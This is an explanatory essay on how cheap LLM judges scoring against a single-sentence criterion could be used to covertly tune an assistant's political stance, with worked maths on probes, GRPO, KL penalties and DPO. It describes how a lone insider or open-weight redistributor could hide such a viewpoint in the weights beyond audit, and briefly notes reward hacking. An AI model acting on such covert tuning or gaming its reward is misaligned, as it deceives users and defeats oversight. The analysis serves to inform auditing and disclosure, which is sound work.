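# Cheap reward models as a way to implant viewpoints in AI assistants

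## What it means to implant a viewpoint in an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. People ask these assistants about code and recipes, but also about taxes, abortion and how to vote. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted a chatbot when deciding whom to support.

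How an assistant answers political questions depends partly on what its developer rewards in training. A reward model is any system that scores answers, and training adjusts the assistant to get higher scores. Building a reward model used to take many human judgements, but an existing language model can now score answers using a criterion, a single sentence describing what a good answer does. Whoever writes that sentence may be able to give the assistant a viewpoint on a political question without its users knowing.

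### How developers train an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) until it predicts the next piece of text well. For OLMo 3, a model whose makers published its training data, the main collection is about four terabytes. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever voice the opening suggests. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, by writing as the think tank.

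In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a far smaller set of example conversations, about three gigabytes for OLMo 3. The model learns to answer a question instead of just continuing the text.

The developer then trains the model on a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. In the newer version, a second language model, called the judge, scores how well an answer meets a given criterion.

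Tam ran the same 84 openings through the version of Llama that had gone through these later stages. The abortion sentence now led to "a complex and sensitive topic" and a list of arguments for and against. The internal signal that separates Republican from Democratic text was still there, but in a narrower range. Tam concludes that training had cut the link between the signal and the output but left the signal in place. This result comes from one small model, but if it holds more widely, a reward for some other voice could draw on distinctions the model already represents.

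A stance can enter at any of these stages, and researchers disagree about which matters most. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. The pretraining collections had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many, and OLMo 3's later training sets had 4.5 to 6.3 times as many. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated with the models' positions at 0.88 on average, and most base models already showed the pattern. The correlation does not establish that the data caused the models' positions.

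Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that viewpoints enter in the later stages of training. They asked seven base models and their finished chat versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. Six of the seven model families shifted in the direction one would guess from the maker's home country, but with so few families this could be chance, and several chat models still ended near neutral. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may hold preferences that a forced choice does not reveal.

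The two results are compatible. Pretraining seems to supply a default stance, which later training can strengthen or override. The later stages are the obvious place to change a stance on purpose, since that doesn't require rebuilding four terabytes of pretraining text.

After training, the operator can still steer the assistant with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user usually doesn't see.

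### Stance, lean and slant

An issue is contested when many informed people hold opposing positions on it and the facts alone do not settle it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) makes this definition usable by listing two canonical positions for each of a set of American issues, for example stricter gun control versus broad Second Amendment rights.

Rent control fits the description, although economists largely agree about part of it. New York elected Zohran Mamdani as mayor in November 2025 on a promise to freeze rents. In covering his victory, Fortune (2025) cited a 2012 poll in which just 2% of top economists thought rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing. A sceptic of the textbook argument, writing for the Bloustein School at Rutgers University, puts the share opposed at 81%. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley, a member of a panel that the Clark Center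 polls, expected sitting tenants to find their homes more affordable and people looking for a home to find fewer available. How to weigh the interests of these two groups is a question of values, and remains open to argument.

Suppose a user asks whether their city should adopt rent control. The assistant could reply in at least three ways:

- It explains that sitting tenants would gain, that newcomers would probably find less to rent and that most economists are opposed, then leaves the weighing to the user.
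- It argues that the city should adopt rent control, because nobody should lose a home to a rising rent.
- It recommends nothing, but spends four paragraphs on shrinking supply and shut-out newcomers and half a sentence on the tenants who would gain.

The reply that argues for adoption has a stance, meaning the position a model states or argues for when asked about a contested issue. The reply with four paragraphs on supply has a slant, meaning one-sided selection, wording or emphasis, with or without a stated position. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes much the same distinction between "personal political expression" and "asymmetric coverage", and notes that an answer can be one-sided even when its individual facts are correct. Slant is harder for users to spot than stance, because noticing an omission takes some prior knowledge of what should have been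 included.

A lean is the average direction of a model's stances across many issues. Measuring one starts with measuring stances, and a single question is a poor instrument for that. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They put each statement in 6 wordings and 12 prompt formats and drew 30 answers to every combination, 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is then

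$$\text{stance}(p,m)=\frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j\in J_p} a_{p,j}\,r_{m,j}$$

Here $J_p$ is the set of statements that bear on the policy, $r_{m,j}$ is the model's response to statement *j*, from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement, and $a_{p,j}$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether agreeing means supporting the policy. A result near zero means the model has no consistent stance on the policy. A model's overall political lean is the average of its stances, with signs flipped where needed so that positive scores all point in the same political direction. This average can hide much of the variation between policies. The models in this study favoured more social welfare and environmental protection but had hardly any consistent position on law and order.

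A model's stance score also depends on how the question is asked. Tam points out that a quiz with only "agree" and "disagree" as answers forces a model that would otherwise list both sides to pick one.

### When a viewpoint deceives the user

A measurable lean is weak evidence that anyone planned it. It may come from the training text or from the reward. In December 2024 MIT News reported on reward models that leaned left even though researchers had trained them on data about what is true. The lean appeared to grow with the size of the model. *Media framing biases and political power*, a study of news about the 2008 US presidential campaign, found that framing in journalism also often favours one side despite reporters' best efforts.

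Other viewpoints are deliberate and public, like a newspaper's editorial line. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made its own public in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which prints examples of the sentences the company has used as training rewards since early 2024. One is meant to produce answers from which "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This even-handedness is also a viewpoint, and a debatable one. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition, and Brookings makes the same point about neutrality. The same training method can serve other aims. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge rates answers from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and a 3 earns the highest reward, but a developer could reward a different number instead.

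A user's own customisation is a separate matter. Someone preparing for a debate may want an hour of one-sided argument, and gets what they asked for. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, lets both users and developers set a point of view. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a change of factual stance takes an explicit instruction, which keeps the shift "transparent and legible". But developers are companies that build products on OpenAI's models, and their customers may never see the instruction. Anthropic likewise allows companies that reach Claude through its programming interface to configure it to their own values. The user then gets a viewpoint the company chose, which the company may or may not disclose. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the promise covers only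 its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Stance tuning is training meant to change a model's stance or slant. It is covert when users are not told about it. Of the cases described here, only covert stance tuning deceives users, because deception requires someone who knows about the viewpoint and a user who has been left to believe there isn't one. Nobody knowingly put an accidental lean there. Users can discount a viewpoint that is published, and users who customise an assistant chose the viewpoint themselves. Under covert tuning, users take a reply as the assistant's best account of the matter when someone else has already decided which side it will favour.

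The boundary is not always clear. A developer who discovers an accidental lean but keeps advertising the model as neutral starts deceiving people without doing any further training. Still, President Trump's Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies the same test of intent, request and disclosure to models that federal agencies buy. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in these models unless the end user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order's leading example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. Many Americans would dispute that choice, so people who agree on the test will still disagree about how to apply it.

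### Who could do it

Four kinds of actor could tune an assistant's stance, and they control different parts of the process.

- The developer controls everything from the pretraining text to the system prompt, along with any filters that block certain answers. A user may be unable to undo the result. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried four alternative ways of prompting on 24 issues. Models from the French company Mistral changed position on 19 of them, while China's DeepSeek never left its pro-Chinese-government position on the four issues where it had one. The test cannot tell at which stage that position got in.
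- An insider at the developer controls whatever their access reaches, perhaps one criterion or the system prompt, and deceives the employer as well as the public. The possibility is not far-fetched: in February 2025, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, xAI pinned a change in Grok's answers on one member of staff.
- A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product inherits the pretraining and adds its own examples, reward and system prompt. If it works through the developer's service, the developer's usage policy applies and the developer can watch. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the company works unobserved.
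- Someone who redistributes an altered open-weight model controls the weights of that copy and nothing else. Other people decide where to run it and what system prompt to put on top. A business that builds on the copy may pass the viewpoint to its customers without knowing it is there.

### Why the price of a reward matters

When people did the scoring, a reward was expensive and hard to keep secret. According to Futurism's *Fire in the Hole*, xAI had about 1,500 "AI tutors", workers and contractors who helped train Grok and earned $35 to $65 an hour. An hour of the whole team's time would cost between $52,500 and $97,500. The tutors also needed instructions, and Business Insider journalists obtained them. Tutors were told to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*. In September 2025, xAI laid off close to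 500 annotators, a third of the team according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), and they all left at once with inside knowledge of the work.

Changing the direction in which training pushes an assistant used to require paying for new judgements. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did it by changing the weights in a rubric they had written. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately and a formula combines using those weights. Two of the rubric's 329 items measured liberal and conservative argument. Raising the weight on one and lowering it on the other shifted the politics of three open-weight models, including on topics left out of the training. Each model scored the answers for its own training, so no outside graders were needed. One person can write a single criterion, rather than a rubric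 with hundreds of items, and run the training alone.

Even when scoring is cheap, a secret change at a large company would have to get past colleagues. OpenAI, for example, counts dozens of people who have contributed text to its Model Spec. The fall in cost probably matters more for a lone insider, or for the small companies and individuals who work with open weights. One person could always write a slanted system prompt, but a system prompt is plain text, which can leak and which some companies, including xAI, publish. Training moves the instruction into the weights, where nobody can simply read it.

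One person's sentence, used as a training criterion, can shift public opinion only if several steps succeed. The judge must produce scores that track the criterion, and training on those scores must change the policy while keeping it useful as an assistant. The trained policy must then take a stance on contested issues and slant everyday answers where the user didn't ask for an opinion. Those answers must persuade the people who read them. The extent of the damage depends on whether outsiders can detect the tuning and whether any rule requires the company to disclose it or allow audits.

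## Turning one sentence into a reward model

To score an answer, a program puts the user's question, the policy's answer and the criterion into a single prompt and asks the judge whether the answer meets the criterion, yes or no. For the rent control question, the criterion might be "A good answer presents the case on each side fairly." The program then converts the judge's output into a number. That number is the whole reward because, unlike with a rubric, there are no other scores to combine.

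### Scores from human comparisons

Developers first built reward models by fitting them to many thousands of human choices between two answers. Such a model gives each answer a score $r$, and the scores predict the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score of −14.5 means nothing until one knows how other answers to the same question scored.

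The score also comes without a reason. Annotators may have preferred an answer because it was accurate, friendly, or just long, and the fitted model learns whatever mix of these qualities predicts their choices. Collecting the judgements also takes a lot of people. The public dataset that Wang and colleagues used contains 40,821 pairs of answers, with written comments by more than 7,000 annotators.

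In 2022 Anthropic replaced part of this labour with a method called constitutional AI. A language model, instead of a person, uses a short list of written principles (the "constitution") to pick the less harmful of two answers. The developer then fits a reward model to the AI's choices in the usual way. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

### Training on one broad principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) cut the list of principles down to a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They wanted to know whether this would discourage five kinds of statement that worry safety researchers, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

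A model with 175 billion parameters wrote most of the 97,706 questions, and a much smaller assistant wrote two answers to each. The large model then received the question, the answers labeled A and B, and the principle. Kundu and colleagues trained the reward model to match the probabilities the large model gave to "A" and "B". The single principle had nine wordings, and the program picked one at random for each comparison. One wording asked which response someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. The researchers varied the wording because earlier work had found that this made reward models more robust. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one idea can be enough than that one fixed sentence can.

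For comparison, Kundu and colleagues trained another reward model on specific principles, four for each of the five traits. They checked how often each reward model scored a harmless answer above a risky one on nine sets of test questions. The model trained on specific principles did a little better on average. The clearest gap was on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the model trained on the broad principle preferred the right answer only about 60% of the time, not far above chance. They suggest that the link between this trait and the good of humanity is tenuous. On ordinary harmful content, which neither set of principles targeted, the broad-principle model did better than both the specific-principle model and a reward model of the same size trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

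The broad principle worked on the five traits only when the fitted reward model was the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and mostly failed at 52 billion. Because of that size requirement, almost no one outside a large company could use the method in 2023.

### Three ways to read a score

Newer methods skip the fitted reward model and take the score directly from the judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this, all with the same judge prompt.

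For a **written verdict**, the judge writes "yes" or "no", sometimes after some reasoning, and the program turns this into 1 or 0. The method is easy to check by eye, but it fails when the judge writes something the program can't parse, and it scores a confident yes and a hesitant one the same.

**A margin.** A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability. The program can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, without letting the judge write anything, and subtract their logarithms:

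$$\Delta=\log P(\text{Yes}\mid q,y,c)-\log P(\text{No}\mid q,y,c)$$

where $q$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the criterion. To get a score between 0 and 1, the program applies the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Suppose the judge reads a balanced answer about rent control and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, "No" 0.1, and other words the remaining 0.1. The margin is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = ln 8, or about 2.08, and the score is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If a more lopsided answer gets 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No", its margin is about 0.22 and its score about 0.56. A written verdict would most likely be "yes" for both answers, but the margin distinguishes them, which is useful because training depends on differences between answers to the same question.

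**A probe.** While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden state $h$ at the end of the prompt and computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The developer fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, leaving the judge unchanged, using examples that a stronger model, the teacher, has labelled. A probe can be right when the judge's written verdict is wrong, because the judge's hidden state may contain information that does not reliably appear in its written output.

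Xie and colleagues tested all three on science questions, each with 6 to 11 criteria. They used four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. The numbers below are macro-F1 scores, a measure of agreement that weights "yes" and "no" labels equally and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Parameters in the judge | Written verdict | Margin | Probe |
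|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

With a probe, the smallest model agreed with GPT-4o more often than the largest model did with either of the other methods. The probe's advantage was much smaller on a second test, where every question had six criteria in a fixed format. There the 8-billion-parameter judge reached an accuracy of 0.888 with written verdicts, 0.907 with the margin and 0.914 with a probe, so a large judge doesn't need a probe when the format is this regular.

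### How small and cheap a judge can be

A judge that agrees with the reference labels may still be a poor guide for training. To test this, Xie and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy several times, changing only the judge, and had GPT-4o grade the answers against the science rubrics. The untrained policy scored 0.232. The score rose to 0.643 after training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe judge and to 0.594 after training with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter judge.

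The probe needed 500 answers, to which GPT-4o gave 3,766 yes-or-no labels. The labels cost about $2.43, which is what one of xAI's lowest-paid tutors earned in roughly four minutes. The probe can be reused in later training runs of the same kind at no further labelling cost.

The probe judge also saved time. It spent 2.33 hours on scoring, while the large judge spent 24.98, or 10.7 times as long. The whole run took 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe judge and 11 hours 12 minutes with the large one, which is only 1.26 times as long, because scoring runs in parallel and the policy still has to write its answers and update its weights.

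The quality comparison is probably biased toward the probe, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels used to train it and graded the final answers. The 8-billion-parameter judge was not trained on those labels. In a blind check by Xie and colleagues, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained policy in 72 of 100 cases, but the check did not include the policy trained with the larger judge. It supports the claim that training with the probe improved the answers, but it is less certain that such a small judge beats one almost five times its size.

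Using a larger probe as the judge did not improve training, either. The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed best with the reference labels, but training with it produced a score of only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly all of the policy's answers high scores, so the scores differed too little to guide training well.

These results all concerned science. A probe fitted on science criteria scored medical answers with a macro-F1 of 0.718, against 0.782 for one fitted on medical criteria, so some of the skill carries over to new subjects. Nobody in this study tested a political criterion. A small judge may easily recognise an openly stated position, since it is there in the text. Slant is likely to be harder, because judging it is very close to judging completeness. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by hand, people and the model disagreed mostly about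 soft qualities such as completeness and clarity, and rarely about hard facts or explicit constraints.

### Reward models built to follow any principle

A general-purpose model used as a judge may follow an unusual criterion poorly, so some researchers train reward models to apply any given principle. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 150 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer, using reference rankings from four large commercial and open models. RewardAnything reads a principle and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers.

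Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on 50 principles that were not in its training data. It ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1, a far larger OpenAI model that had also been used in making the answer key. The original Qwen3 scored 71.3%, and three conventional reward models scored between 63% and 71.4%. Without the written reasoning, RewardAnything's score fell to 73.9%.

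The researchers then used the reward model to retrain a policy with one written principle, 2,000 prompts, and no human comparisons. The principle was to refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing harmless ones, and decline gently while offering an alternative. Although it counted as one principle, it was a fairly elaborate text that ranked several competing goals. The retrained policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests and phrased more of its refusals constructively.

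Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took their principles from human annotators' written feedback. For example, when an annotator wrote that some code lacked comments, a language model recorded the principle "includes inline comments" with the label "no". The team kept a principle only if other annotators of the same answer had made much the same point, which reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Merging duplicates left 1,414 distinct principles, most of them single words such as "clarity".

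They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and used how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" as the reward. The model produces only one word, so scoring takes less than a tenth of a second. A second version that reasons first takes more than ten seconds, and was better at judging whether answers were correct. On 487 human-labelled pairs covering qualities such as relevance and repetition, the fast version chose correctly 91.6% of the time and the slow version 83.8%. A conventional reward model trained on similar data reached 89.5% on the same pairs without being told which quality to look for. The fast version's advantage over a conventional model is therefore small for common qualities such as clarity, but it matters more when somebody wants a standard that ordinary annotators wouldn't apply on their own.

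In the training run that followed, the policy received only the scores and never saw the principles. A sentence stating a political criterion would likewise shape the policy's weights without appearing in its prompt. But neither project tested political principles, and a model trained to recognise clarity might be worse at recognising ideology. The rubric experiment by Gaebler and colleagues is still the best evidence that a judge can apply a political criterion.

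### What the judge adds

A criterion rarely settles every case. Under "presents the case on each side fairly", an answer about rent control might give more room to the case against it, because most economists oppose it. Or it might give both cases equal room, because the choice between sitting tenants and newcomers is a question of values. The judge has to apply one of these readings, and the choice will affect the scores of thousands of answers.

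*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges, who apply written rules to cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee. When rules and precedents allow several outcomes, a court chooses among them based on considerations such as justice or policy, and the judge's values matter more the less the case resembles earlier ones. The comparison holds only up to a point, because a court publishes reasons that later courts can follow or criticise, whereas a margin or a probe produces only a number.

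Kundu and colleagues think their method has a potentially huge problem because "good for humanity" leaves the interpretation to the AI. They expect that interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, through the pretraining data. In one example, they asked a policy trained on the broad principle and on human comparisons for helpfulness whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country". It declined to give an opinion, but in the next sentence it counted welcoming immigrants among "important human values". None of the principle's nine wordings mentions immigration. One reply is not enough to tell whether the remark came from the judge, the human comparisons or the policy's earlier training, but it does show that a policy trained on a principle with no political content can still lean politically while claiming to be neutral.

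Studies that examine the reward models themselves provide better evidence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, fitted to the same human preferences, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, the Llama group ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma group did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed across 27 negative versions, such as asking for the worst thing ever, which is consistent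 with the same difference in values. The underlying language models already differed in this way before anyone trained them as reward models.

Human preference data reduced the difference but did not reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With 100,000 or more, it mostly disappeared between Llama and Gemma, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. These findings concern one-word answers, which are very different from a paragraph on housing policy. They still matter for a judge that scores from a single-sentence criterion, because it may have had no preference data of this kind to weaken the values it started with, leaving only the criterion to counteract them.

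Some inherited values are political. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments behind the MIT News report on reward models trained for truthfulness. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a small open model, on each of four datasets of true and false statements, producing twelve reward models. They then used these to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. Eleven of the twelve models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

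The team found very little political material in the datasets and removed it before training, so it is an unlikely cause of the lean. They also tested whether false statements and conservative ones shared a style, such as frequent negation. That could explain the result on one dataset but not on the other three, and the cause remains unknown. The lean was strongest on labour unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the reward models favoured the right-leaning statements. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and a language model wrote the test statements, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current judges. The finding is still a warning that neutral-sounding criteria can introduce an unintended political lean, since this one appeared when the reward was for truth alone and political material had been removed from the data.

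In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with the public by having them score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into percentages and measured how close these came to the answers of 60 social groups. The models differed greatly in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views were among the poorest matches.

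This is somewhat at odds with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, especially since one reward model, UltraRM, was in both studies. Differences in how the studies measured opinions may explain part of the discrepancy. If a reward model gives all the answers to a survey question similar scores, its percentages are nearly even, and it will look most like whichever group is most divided. Scoring pairs of opposed statements avoids this problem but can't show whose opinions a model matches. Most of Elle's data dates from 2024 and covers models that are now old, so the exact ranking matters less than the fact that seven separately built reward models largely agreed on it.

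Elle also tried to steer the models. Before each question, the prompt described a person from some group, told the model to answer as a member of that group, or included a survey reply that revealed membership. The effects were very small, and in most cases the model matched the group better without the steering. This rules out the assumption that every reward model will adopt a viewpoint on request. It doesn't rule out controlling a reward with one sentence, because these models were trained on human comparisons and not to follow instructions about whose standard to apply. A description of a person is also an indirect way to state a standard. The conventional reward models that did poorly on Yu and colleagues' principles also hadn't been trained to follow such instructions.

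Clearer criteria leave the judge less to decide. Yu and colleagues tried different wordings of the principle on a standard test of reward models and got the best results from structured rules that ranked the goals by priority. Kundu and colleagues' specific principles likewise helped most on the trait that the broad one barely affected. But even a precise sentence doesn't determine the reward by itself. Changing the judge's base model or the method of reading the score will change how some answers rank. A probe also inherits the teacher's interpretation of the criterion, because its weights are fitted to the teacher's labels. To reconstruct what a policy was rewarded for, an auditor would need the criterion, the exact version of the judge, the method of reading the score and, if there was a probe, the labels used to fit it.

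## Training an assistant on the score, and what it costs

A score affects an assistant only when training uses it to adjust the assistant's weights. Developers usually do this by having the assistant imitate the best-scoring answer to each question, pushing it towards answers that score above average and away from those that score below, or training it on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Imitating the best answer

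Gaebler and colleagues used imitation in their rubric experiment. They first built a pool of about nine answers to each political question. A model that gets the same question nine times tends to write nine similar answers, so they added instructions asking for particular mixes, such as a brief case for one side and a well-developed case for the other. The reward model scored the pool once, and a program picked the winner:

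$$y^*(x)=\underset{y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y)$$

The answer $y^*$ has the highest score $r$ in the pool $\mathcal{Y}(x)$. Supervised fine-tuning then made the policy more likely to write that answer.

During this kind of training, the judge never scores the policy's own answers, so the policy can't find answers that the judge overrates. The policy also learns nothing from the eight losing answers.

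### Comparing answers within a group

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy keeps writing new answers as it trains. At each step it writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and a program works out each answer's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the group's average. *FairJudge* (2026) gives the formula as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

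where $G$ is the number of answers, $\mu$ their mean score and $s$ the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

Suppose the policy writes four answers about rent control and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.274, so the advantages are about 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. Training makes the wording of the first answer much more likely, the second slightly more likely, and the other two less likely. A limit on each update stops any single step from changing the probabilities too much.

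*Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026) sets every advantage to zero when all four answers to a question get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from that question. This would happen if a judge wrote "yes" for all four.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the overall size of the gaps between scores. If the judge scores the four answers almost equally, at 0.54, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.47, the advantages are exactly the same as before. A weak political preference in the judge can therefore affect training as much as a strong one, provided it is consistent and the answers don't differ in anything else that affects the judge's scores. This makes the values a judge inherits from its base model more worrying than their strength suggests.

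GRPO can also train stances directly when an answer key exists. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to reproduce the survey answers of a particular voter or party, rewarding each match.

### The penalty for drifting

Many small updates can take a policy far from where it started, so developers often subtract a penalty from the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes one in its version of GRPO. In its simplest form, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

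$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy gives each answer the same probability as the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does, and grows as their probabilities become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty for this divergence is.

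This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal because the objective, rewritten in terms of $\pi^*$, is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

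Say that 30% of the original model's answers argue for rent control, and that these score 1 point higher than all the others. With $\beta=0.5$, their weight grows by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.39$, and their new share is

$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.3\times 7.39+0.7}\approx 0.76$$

A full point is the largest possible gap when scores run from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.33, like the one between the balanced and lopsided answers in the earlier margin example, would raise the share only to about 45%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 with the full gap would raise the share above 99.9%.

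Real training departs from this ideal in several ways:

- The formula multiplies what is already there. If the original model takes a position once in a million answers, the policy will almost never write one for the judge to reward.
- It treats every question separately, but all answers come from the same weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on right-leaning text about race also moved a model's positions on the economy.
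- Training stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the policy has reached the optimum, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective size of the reward gap. Some versions, including the one in *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize*, have no drift penalty at all.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the formula for the optimum around. Solving it for the reward gives

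$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

so the reward of an answer depends on how much more likely the tuned policy is to write it than the original model was. In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and $Z(x)$, which nobody can easily compute, cancels out. Training can then lower this loss directly:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

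Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. To lower the loss, the policy has to favour the better answer over the worse one more than the original model did.

The judge is no longer needed once the pairs exist. In the rent control example, a developer could pair the answer that scored 0.9 with the one that scored 0.2, and standard DPO would not use the size of the gap. The training file would contain the questions and ranked answers but might omit the criterion, in which case an auditor who received only this file would have to infer the criterion from the rankings.

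### How training on a score goes wrong

The most familiar failure is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that optimising against a learned reward model beyond a certain point makes answers worse, as scored by a better reward model.

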